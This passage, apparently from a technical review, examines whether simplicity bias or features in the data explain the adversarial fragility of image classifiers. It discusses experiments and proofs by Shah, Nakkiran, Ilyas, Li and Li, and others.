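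These results show that a cluster-based classifier can be useful on real images, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary training meets the theorems' conditions. The encoder had already undergone adversarial training, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues then had to fine-tune it to make the features more Gaussian. Their model also has a single cluster per class, whereas feature averaging requires several. Clusters in feature space do not by themselves protect against changes in pixels, because an encoder can map two nearly identical images to distant features.

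## Do networks rely on the simplest feature, and does that make them fragile?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. Feature averaging, which gives a ReLU network a nearly flat boundary where a bent one would be more robust, looks like one instance of it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed simplicity bias as a general reason for adversarial vulnerability in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. The bias is about as strong as it could be on datasets they built so that several different features predict the label. It is much less clear whether simplicity bias explains the fragility of ordinary image classifiers.

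### Slabs, digits and photographs

Shah and colleagues treat each coordinate of the input, or each block of coordinates, as a feature. They measure its simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In a "linear" coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one piece is enough. In a "k-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate across k separate intervals, so a classifier needs k − 1 pieces.

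Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five slabs. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every input correctly. Another has one five-slab coordinate and 49 with seven slabs. They also rotate the data at random, so that the simple feature doesn't line up with a single input coordinate.

The image version stacks an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class show a 0 above a car, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck. The digit is the simple feature only by analogy, since nobody counted the linear pieces needed to tell cars from trucks.

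To test whether a trained network uses a feature, Shah and colleagues replace that feature's values in each test input with those from another input chosen at random. The feature keeps its usual range but no longer carries information about the label. They then measure the network's AUC, which is how well its output ranks positive inputs above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5.

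| Dataset | Simplest feature | AUC after randomising it | AUC after randomising all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 5-slab | Linear coordinate | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 49 7-slab | 5-slab coordinate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit above photograph | Digit | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the image row covers four standard convolutional networks. The result was the same when the data had one linear coordinate and 249 slab coordinates. The networks also did not use the photographs, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

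The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. Switching between SGD, Adam and RMSProp made no difference, and neither did three other activation functions, dropout or a weight penalty. In linear models, by contrast, the optimiser determines how the weight is spread over the coordinates.

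The starting weights affected which features the trained network used. Shah and colleagues started training from weights between random ones and those of a network that had already learned the slabs. When the starting weights were halfway between the two or closer to random, the trained network used only the linear coordinate. When they were closer to the slab network's, the trained network still relied on the slabs to some extent. So both kinds of solution exist, and training from random weights reaches the simpler kind.

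Networks can rely on a simpler feature even when a more complex one would allow higher accuracy. In one dataset, the linear coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 seven-slab coordinates allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues trained each of six networks with 180 combinations of settings. The best version of each network still used only the linear coordinate, with test accuracies from 94.0% to 94.9%.

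### The cost of ignoring the other features

In the 50-coordinate dataset, the gap between neighbouring intervals of opposite classes is 0.2 in every coordinate. Two inputs with different labels therefore differ by at least 0.2 in each coordinate, so the l2 distance between them is at least 0.2 × √50, or 1.41. A classifier that labels each point by the nearest region where examples can occur withstands every perturbation shorter than half that distance, or 0.71. With d coordinates, this guaranteed radius is 0.1√d, so it grows with the number of features.

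A network that uses only the linear coordinate has its boundary at zero on that coordinate, so its robust radius is between 0.1 and 1, depending on the input, however many other coordinates there are. Shah and colleagues describe a network that uses all d coordinates as a vote among d classifiers, one for each coordinate. To overturn the vote, an attacker has to shift a fixed share of the coordinates by a fixed amount each, which takes a perturbation of order √d.

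They then computed universal perturbations for the trained networks. The simplest feature received 99.6% of the l2 budget on the linear-and-slab data, 99.9% on the data with only slabs, and 99.3% on the images. On the synthetic data, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had essentially the same universal perturbation, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. These figures are a useful check, but they add little to the randomisation test, because if a network's output doesn't respond to a feature, perturbing that feature can't change the output.

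### Using every feature is not enough

An averaged ReLU network is fragile because it simply sums many features. The robust rule first applies a threshold to each coordinate to get a vote, so a small change to the coordinate doesn't alter its vote. This extra step makes the robust rule more complicated than the fragile one.

Nakkiran (2019) gives an example in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. Each input coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 coordinates, their sum averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 200, so the sign of the sum is wrong about three times in 100,000. But an attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.05 can move the sum by 2,000. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1,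 no shift smaller than 1 has any effect.

Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier on these data misclassifies at least a constant fraction of inputs under attack, however large n is. Among classifiers that add up some of the coordinates, those that use more are more accurate but easier to attack. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness can therefore come from restricting the type of classifier, even when the data allow both.

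Another of Nakkiran's constructions makes the gap in complexity exponential. The label is a function of n bits that no feasible computation can predict better than guessing. The input contains those bits and one more coordinate that reveals the label, but this coordinate's two values are close enough for an attacker to erase the difference. A classifier that reads this coordinate makes no errors without an attack, but a robust classifier has to compute the hard function.

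This is as much an alternative to the implicit-bias hypothesis as support for it. If no available network can compute the robust rule, a different training method would not help. Shah and colleagues' slabs are a different case, because their networks learned the complex features as soon as the simple one was removed. Nakkiran mentions that the robust network may be outside the class searched, or that gradient descent may fail to find it. The constructions can't establish which is true for natural images.

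### What the theorems prove

Shah and colleagues prove their result for a small version of the slab data. The first coordinate equals the label. The second is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones, and the remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise. They train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent on the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's correct-class output reaches 1. After a constant number of steps, the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, and its weights on the first coordinate are larger than those on the second by a factor of at least order √d.

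The theorem is good evidence of simplicity bias, but on these data the bias barely reduces robustness. In the two informative coordinates, the negative examples are at (−1, 0) and the positive ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The linear boundary is at distance 1 from all of them. The classes are √5 apart, so no classifier that uses only these two coordinates can have a radius above 1.12 on every example. If the network in the theorem ignores the noise, its radius on the negative examples can't exceed 1, because it has no bias terms and so its output is zero when both informative coordinates are zero, which is a distance of 1 from the negative examples.

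Shah and colleagues state that the result also holds when the classes are much closer together in the linear coordinate than in the slab. Relying on the linear coordinate would then lose more robustness. With the linear coordinate at ±0.1, the linear boundary has a radius of 0.1, while a classifier with suitable biases could reach a radius of 0.51.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a much more general version, for networks with bias terms. They assume that the coordinates are independent once the label is known, that exactly one of them is linearly separable, and that at least one other separates the classes with a nonlinear boundary. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with suitable random starting weights, if gradient flow converges, the final network depends only on the linearly separable coordinate. The proof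 uses a result by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach that such networks reach the largest possible parameter-space margin, so simplicity bias here is a consequence of margin maximisation.

Under these conditions, the gap between the classes is at least 2 in the linear coordinate and at most 1 in any other. The simple feature is therefore the hardest single feature to overturn, and the network is fragile only by comparison with one that also uses many others. With 100 other coordinates whose gaps are close to 1, the classes would be about √(4 + 100) = 10.2 apart, and the best radius would be about 5.1, compared with 1 for the trained network. With one other coordinate, the best radius would be 1.12 again.

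Training can also settle on a simple boundary when a bent one has the larger parameter-space margin. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, study networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. They first prove that if the data are linearly separable and every input x comes with its mirror image −x under the opposite label, gradient flow from small weights very probably reaches the widest-margin linear classifier. In this case, that classifier also has the largest parameter-space margin.

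They then show that three extra examples can spoil this for any linearly separable dataset. Suppose the original data are a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The extra examples, all positive, are at (H, 0), (ε, K) and (ε, −K), where H and K are large and ε is tiny. While the weights are still small, the distant point (H, 0) pulls the units towards the horizontal direction. Later the other two extra points dominate, but their vertical pulls cancel, so the network ends with a vertical boundary through the origin.

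Lyu and colleagues study the parameter-space margin, but the loss of robustness is easy to calculate. A perturbation of length ε moves either of the last two examples to the boundary. The bent boundary x₁ = −|x₂| also classifies all five examples correctly, and it is at least 0.7 from each of them. Four leaky ReLU units without biases can represent it. So the simple boundary is fragile here, and training does not find a robust network of the same kind even though one exists. The data are contrived, and the argument covers only the training examples.

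### Ensembles and adversarial training

If each network picks one feature, an obvious remedy is to combine several networks. Shah and colleagues tried this on small training sets. When all the coordinates were 5-slabs, networks with different random starts picked different coordinates, and combining ten of them raised test accuracy by about 20 percentage points from about 75%. When the data had one simple but noisy coordinate, every network picked it and made the same mistakes, so combining them left accuracy at 75%. They measured accuracy only without attacks, so the experiment is relevant to robustness only because it shows which features networks choose.

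The adversarial training experiment used 20 coordinates. Ten were 5-slabs with narrow gaps, and ten were 7-slabs with gaps three times as wide. A classifier that used all 20 coordinates could withstand l2 perturbations of 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer trained successfully at perturbation budgets up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs and ignoring the 7-slabs. At budgets of 0.30 and above, where they would have needed both kinds of slab, accuracy fell to 50%. Wider networks did no better. So adversarial training brought the networks close to the maximum robustness possible with the simpler 5-slabs but failed beyond it. That may be a failure of optimisation more than a preference for simple features.

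The digit-and-photograph experiment is harder to square with the explanation. At an l-infinity budget of 0.30, nearly ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave at most 0.1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to between 98.1% and 99.1%, and Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. (Their table gives about 50% accuracy after randomising the photographs, which would mean the opposite. It gives the same figure for the ordinary networks, which ignored the photographs in every other test, so the column is probably mislabelled.)

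Shah and colleagues present this as a failure to reach the best possible robustness, but at that budget there were at most two percentage points left to gain. A network that used only the digit could be almost perfectly robust, so the ordinary networks must have been fragile because of how they used the digit, not because they relied on it. They may have used a simpler function of the pixels than the adversarially trained networks did, in which case simplicity bias might still be to blame, but comparing whole digits with whole photographs can't detect that.

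### Other definitions of simplicity

In the slab data, unlike in natural images, the features are independent given the label, and the experimenters know in advance what they are. Applying the idea that networks rely on the simplest feature to real data requires another definition of simplicity, and the existing definitions don't agree.

Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias as dependence on a few directions of the input. In a network with this bias, replacing everything outside those directions with values from another input hardly changes the output, even though a second network could classify well using only the information outside them. They trained two-layer networks on the features of a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet. On a two-class set of ordinary photographs, a single direction was enough to preserve most of the accuracy. Accuracy was 93.1% on intact inputs, 89.9%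 after they replaced everything else, and 49.5% after they replaced only that direction. On photographs of land birds and water birds, three directions were enough, and the corresponding accuracies were 91.9%, 91.5% and 62.5%.

This extends the evidence for simplicity bias beyond hand-built features, but only to the last two layers of a classifier. The invariance was also weaker than on the slab data, since replacing the other directions changed the outputs by 25% to 34%. Morwani and colleagues then removed the important directions, trained a second network on the remainder, and combined the two networks. The pair withstood Gaussian noise in the ResNet features much better than a pair trained independently. Morwani and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

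Their definition also counts an averaged ReLU network as simple because it depends on at most two directions, even though those directions combine every cluster in the data. Shah and colleagues' account would treat such a network quite differently, since its fragility comes from adding up too many features, whereas the slab networks are fragile because they use too few.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by description length. They model training as a search for the rule p that minimises

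L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. As N grows, accuracy matters more and the preferred rule becomes more complex. This can help or hurt. More data can move a network from a misleading background colour to the shape of an object, or from the shape to an intricate cue that happens to work only in the training data. In tests on coloured digits with watermarks, the features that networks used changed along the predicted path. The robustness at issue was to changes in the data distribution, not to attacks.

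When all the features are perfectly predictive, D is zero for each of them and the simplest is preferred at any N, as on the main slab data. The noisy version is a harder test for this theory. In a tenth of its 40,000 examples, the linear coordinate gives no information about the label, so relying on that coordinate adds about 4,000 bits. An explicit slab rule, written as a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds, would take far fewer bits. Either a network needs many more bits to represent a slab rule than an explicit description does, or training does not compress the data as well as the theory assumes.

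What counts as simple may also depend on the network. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) ranked pairs of CIFAR-100 classes by how accurately various models could separate them. The models' rankings were positively correlated, but some only weakly.

### Evidence from natural images

Simple features may well be the more stable ones on natural images. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) reports that more complex features varied more than simple ones in a test with Gaussian noise on 2,000 ImageNet images. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, as Nakkiran's example shows, but the result is still evidence against a general rule that simple features are fragile.

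In the most direct test so far, Chang, Wang and Sun (*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, 2025) changed the strength of simplicity bias in three CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained to match images with text, and then attacked them. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and measured simplicity bias as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse image content to its sensitivity to fine detail. To strengthen the bias, they used smoother activations in the two ResNets and smaller scaling factors in the vision transformer. They attacked the models using PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.03.

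| Model | Bias: weaker → stronger | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 → 2.39 | 96.0% → 96.7% | 41.2% → 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 → 0.85 | 96.9% → 97.0% | 33.9% → 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 → 3.31 | 97.7% → 98.0% | 32.5% → 17.3% |

In all three models, a stronger bias went with lower accuracy under attack and slightly higher clean accuracy. With a stronger bias, the ResNet-50's accuracy also rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on new images from a separate CIFAR-10 test set. Shah and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern.

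However, the attacks look too weak to settle the matter. An ordinary network should have almost no accuracy left at this budget; Crawford and colleagues measured 0.7% for their ResNet-50. Chang and colleagues also ran a multi-step attack that left 88% of images correctly classified by the ResNet-50, even though a single-step attack at the same budget left only 54%. Smoother activations can make gradients more useful to an attacker, so some of the apparent loss of robustness may instead reflect a more effective attack. Under an attack that uses only the model's outputs, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 15.6% to 3.6% as the bias grew stronger, but the transformer's stayed near 91%.

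The pattern does not hold between models either. By Chang and colleagues' measure, the unmodified ResNet-101 has a much weaker simplicity bias than the unmodified ResNet-50, yet it was less robust to PGD attacks.

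## Does training prefer fragile features, or does the data simply contain them?

Photographs may contain fragile patterns that help to predict the label. Training for accuracy would then encourage networks to use them, whatever the training method's implicit bias. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues for this explanation, and its experiments leave little doubt that ordinary networks use such patterns. It is less clear whether training favors fragile patterns over robust ones that would fit the data equally well.

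### Features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays positive when an attacker chooses each perturbation δ, within a fixed budget, to make that value as small as possible. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average without an attack and a negative one under attack. Ordinary training lowers a loss computed only on unperturbed inputs, so the objective does not favour robust features.

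The sum of the 40,000 weakly informative coordinates in Nakkiran's example from the previous section is a useful, non-robust feature. Scaled to variance one, it averages 0.97, and it falls to −1.46 when an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.05. Rounding the coordinates before adding them gives the same sum on every unperturbed input, but the rounded sum stays at 0.97 under the attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objects to the definition of non-robust features because every robust feature, like the rounded sum, has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. Under this definition, every dataset contains non-robust features, so their presence can't settle whether the vulnerability comes from the data or the training method.

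Fragility comes most clearly from the data when the most accurate classifier is itself fragile. Suppose an input has two independent Gaussian coordinates. The first averages ±1, depending on the class, with standard deviation 0.5, and the second averages ±0.1 with standard deviation 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is wrong 2.3% of the time, and one that uses only the second is wrong less than once in a million. The best classifier uses both, weighting each by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 4 and 250. Its boundary is 0.12 from the average input of either class, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first coordinate. A training method that finds the most accurate classifier will therefore find a fragile one, even if the method has no bias toward fragile features.

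Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this Gaussian problem. They prove that adversarial training in effect inflates the estimated variances, proportionally most for the coordinates that vary least, so the classifier relies less on those coordinates. But they also describe a dataset on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate, including one that is perfectly robust, yet ordinary training learns a fragile one, as the implicit-bias hypothesis predicts. Their results on photographs could therefore reflect fragile features in the data or a bias in training towards such features.

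### A training set built from a robust network

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove features from photographs directly, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to filter them out. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to bring its activations in the ResNet-50's last hidden layer close to those of the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Features that the ResNet-50 did not use should then be unrelated to the label, because they came from the random starting image.

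They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the usual way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | No attack | l2 attack, size 0.25 | l2 attack, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
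| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller perturbation budget, and the gain held under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. Robust accuracy was still far below what adversarial training achieves, partly because the rebuilt training images differ from photographs. It was 62.5% when the test images were rebuilt too.

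In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out that this result refutes any claim that gradient descent, or any other standard ingredient of training, produces fragile networks on every dataset. The implicit-bias hypothesis makes the weaker claim that training favours fragile features when the data offer a choice, and the filter largely removed that choice. Engstrom and colleagues also deny having claimed that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset, since some models might not learn a fragile feature that is present in the data.

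The robustness may also be narrower than the table suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that a classifier trained on a robust dataset of this kind had only limited robustness to AutoAttack under the l-infinity norm. A mismatch of norms could explain part of that, because Ilyas and colleagues built their dataset from a network trained against l2 perturbations of length 0.5, whereas an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of l2 length 1.7.

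### Learning from wrong labels

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features alone are enough to learn from. For each training image, they picked a target class, used a PGD attack to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. The perturbations were small, with an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so to a person the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these images and labels and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

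| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine animal classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that carries over to real photographs.

The version with random targets does not fully rule out learning from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. The feature starts out unrelated to the randomly assigned label, but each attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned class, and a network can learn from that faint correlation. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* and found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy.

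The next-class version closes the loophole. With two classes, an attacked cat image has a feature value of 0.9 but the label "dog", so a network that learns from this feature learns the rule backwards. The same reasoning answers a worry Goh raised in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that a feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that an attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images would do badly on clean ones.

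The next-class version is also a rare direct test of what training prefers on photographs, because two rules fit its labels. A network can recognise the visible object and answer with the next class, or it can use the fragile patterns in the perturbation and answer with the target class. On unaltered photographs, the first rule would give the next class and the second would give the true class. The trained network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the rule based on visible objects was learnable.

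In this experiment, ordinary training leaned towards the fragile rule although a robust one was available. This result is closer to the implicit-bias hypothesis than to the slogan in the paper's title. However, the attack had artificially strengthened the fragile evidence in every training image. In ordinary photographs, fragile evidence may be much weaker relative to the visible evidence.

### Why the wrong labels work

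The attacked network already fits the relabelled images, because the attack altered each image until the network gave it the new label. The network also classifies ordinary photographs well. Training produced such a network once, so training on the relabelled images may produce a similar one.

The earlier example shows how. It has 100 orthogonal cluster centres of length 100, and a shift of 1 along every centre is enough to defeat the averaged classifier. Suppose an attacker gives 10,000 inputs random labels and shifts each input by 1 along every centre, in the direction of its new label. A network with tiny starting weights first moves towards the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The shifts all push this sum towards each centre's true class, contributing 10,000 along each centre. Each input also has a component of 100 along its own cluster's centre, but only about 100 inputs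 belong to each cluster and their random signs mostly cancel, leaving about 1,000. The shifts therefore outweigh the inputs' original components, and the network learns the correct rule even though the labels are random.

If the attacker reverses every label instead, the inputs' own components no longer cancel and point the wrong way. Shifts of size 1 exactly balance them, and any larger shift moves the sum towards the correct rule. The attack also begins to succeed at size 1. In 2024 Soichiro Kumano and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and orthogonal training inputs, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise.

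The fragility in this example comes from implicit bias rather than the data, because a far more robust network also fits the clusters. Relabelling still works here, so its success on CIFAR-10 is consistent with either training or the data causing all the fragility there.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison and regard both results as the transfer of features they had proposed. For example, a moderately accurate model might classify a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green, and a new network trained on that error would learn to associate green with frogs. Learning from wrong labels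 is therefore evidence of predictive features in general, and the relabelling experiment is evidence of fragile ones only because its perturbations were small.

### Attacks without useful features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't contain features that another network can learn. An ordinary targeted attack on a ResNet-18 lowers the network's loss for the target class. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the loss of ten other ResNet-18s for the *true* class. Both attacks fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time.

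Nakkiran then checked how often the attacks transferred to a newly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with each of them.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfer to a new network | True class, after training on relabelled images | Next class, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
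| Nakkiran's, l2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost nothing from the perturbations and relied on the visible objects instead. So an ordinary network has some weaknesses that it shares with other networks and some of its own, like those Crawford and colleagues later found.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing the "bugs" would still leave the shared features for an attacker to exploit. They add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because Nakkiran's examples neither transfer nor contain useful features. In their own experiments, attacks on the original network transferred most often to the architectures that learned best from the relabelled images.

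Another part of their reply is harder to defend. They argue that if PGD leaked only a little fragile information into the images, a network trained on them would still mostly follow the visible objects, whereas theirs mostly followed the perturbations. But in Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD under the l-infinity norm, the network gave the next class more often than the true one, 40.4% against 23.7%. Among other differences, the replication used a smaller network, ten attack steps instead of 100 and, for the l2 attack, a budget five times as large. Whatever the reason, the preference for fragile features in this kind of experiment depends on the setup.

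Nakkiran's other example is a dataset that seems to contain no fragile direction. Every image is entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier based on overall brightness withstands l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training images, including those with wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

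Nakkiran treats this as overfitting, as do Engstrom and colleagues, who note that the networks stay robust without the label noise. But the result also fits the implicit-bias hypothesis well. A rule that goes by brightness everywhere except in tiny boxes around the roughly 1,000 mislabelled images would fit every training label. For a typical new image, the nearest mislabelled image of the same colour differs by about 0.19 in at least one pixel, so the rule withstands perturbations nearly that large. Fitting the noise therefore does not require a boundary within 0.01 of almost every image, but training put one there. It is unknown whether a ResNet-18 could represent the boxes with reasonable weights.

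### Do other learning methods find these features useful?

Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether fragile features help with tasks other than the supervised one they came from. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' filtering method, and trained encoders on them with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on natural images.

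Li, Wang and colleagues scored each dataset by its worst result over these three methods and ordinary supervised learning. The robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.307. In Ilyas and colleagues' supervised tests, the two had been nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning rather than truly useful features.

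This conclusion depends on what "useful" means. The supervised networks did classify new, unaltered photographs with these features, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires. The other methods might ignore the features simply because they are faint. A method that reconstructs pixels gains little by learning faint patterns, and contrastive learning discards whatever its alterations of the image destroy. The filter was also a supervised network, which gives supervised learning an advantage.

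The finding mildly supports the implicit-bias hypothesis, because the fragile patterns are there for every method, but how much a network uses them depends on how it learns. However, the comparison changes the training objective, so it can't show what gradient descent prefers when the objective stays the same. The encoders trained on the robust dataset were mostly not robust to AutoAttack, so avoiding fragile features in the data was not enough to protect them.

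### A proof that training can prefer the fragile feature

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models each image as a collection of many patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern specific to the class, like the ears of a cat. The others contain a weak pattern that is equally specific but looks like noise. An l-infinity attacker can replace the weak patterns with those of another class but can't erase the strong one. The paper proves that a network that detects only the strong patterns and a network that detects only the weak ones can both bring the training loss close to zero, but only the first is robust.

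Li and Li train a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every image patch and adds up the results. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU, cubic for small inputs and linear for larger ones. They prove that ordinary gradient descent from random weights of a standard size learns the weak patterns but barely learns the strong ones. The network is accurate on new images, but a perturbation that depends only on the data, not on the trained weights, makes it misclassify nearly all of them. With adversarial training, the same network becomes robust.

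The proof follows two numbers for each filter: A, its alignment with the strong pattern, and B, its alignment with the weak one. Early in training, while the activation is cubic, each step adds approximately

c · A² · Σα³ to A, and c · B² · Σβ³ to B,

where α and β are the strengths of the strong and weak patterns, the sums run over the patches that contain them, and c is a small constant. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has strength 2 and fifteen have strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The squares make this a race with an abrupt finish. If A and B start equal, A has only about doubled by the time B shoots up. The loss then falls towards zero and there is almost no gradient left with which to learn the strong pattern.

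Adversarial training changes how A and B grow because the attack can cancel the weak patterns but not the strong one. Once the network relies on the weak patterns enough for the attack to target them, B stops growing while A continues to grow. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and then began to rise.

This is a strong result for the hypothesis, since robust and fragile solutions both exist in this case and ordinary training provably reaches the fragile one. But training favors whichever pattern grows faster, fragile or not, and that depends on how strong each pattern is in the data and how many patches contain it. If the single strong patch in the simulation had strength 2.5 instead of 2, its cube would be 15.6 and the strong pattern would grow faster. Li and Li assume that there are enough weak patches for the weak patterns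 to grow faster. If a strong pattern is ten times as strong as a weak one, this requires more than 1,000 weak patches for every strong one, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixel positions.

In Min and Vidal's experiments, a higher power in the activation helped units to specialise and made the network robust. With the cubic activation here, specialisation instead makes the network rely on the fragile pattern, because that pattern gives the larger early gradient.

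Li and Li tested the theory on images by again using the filtering method, this time to build robust and non-robust versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They tracked how accurately networks classified each version during training. Under ordinary training, the networks mainly learned to classify the non-robust version, while adversarial training limited this and improved accuracy on the robust one. The measurement is somewhat circular because they filtered the non-robust images with an ordinary network, so other ordinary networks are likely to do well on them.

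*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a different theory. It proves that, in certain tasks, ordinary training of a ReLU network learns features that generalise well but are not robust, so a shortage of training examples can't be the cause. Adversarial training then changes the features themselves, making them robust. On this view, the fault lies in how the network represents the pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as the cause, which would also be a fault in representation.

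### Which features does training learn first?

Li and Li's race suggests that networks learn fragile features from the start and then have no reason to learn robust ones. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found the opposite order. They used a theory of very wide networks, in which the weights move so little that the output changes almost linearly with them. The network then behaves like a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

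Θ(x, x′) = ∇N(θ; x) · ∇N(θ; x′)

where N is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to the weights θ. Evaluating this for every pair of training inputs gives a matrix, and each eigenvector of the matrix defines one feature. The features add up to the network's prediction. Under gradient flow with the squared loss, the share of a feature learned by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue in suitable units, so a feature with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long.

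Tsilivis and Kempe calculated these features for MNIST and for the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10, then measured each feature's accuracy as a classifier with and without a one-step attack. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognisable. One seemed to follow the dominant colour of the image and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label on clean images but not under attack. Wide networks therefore fit robust features first and add fragile ones later, which raises accuracy but reduces robustness.

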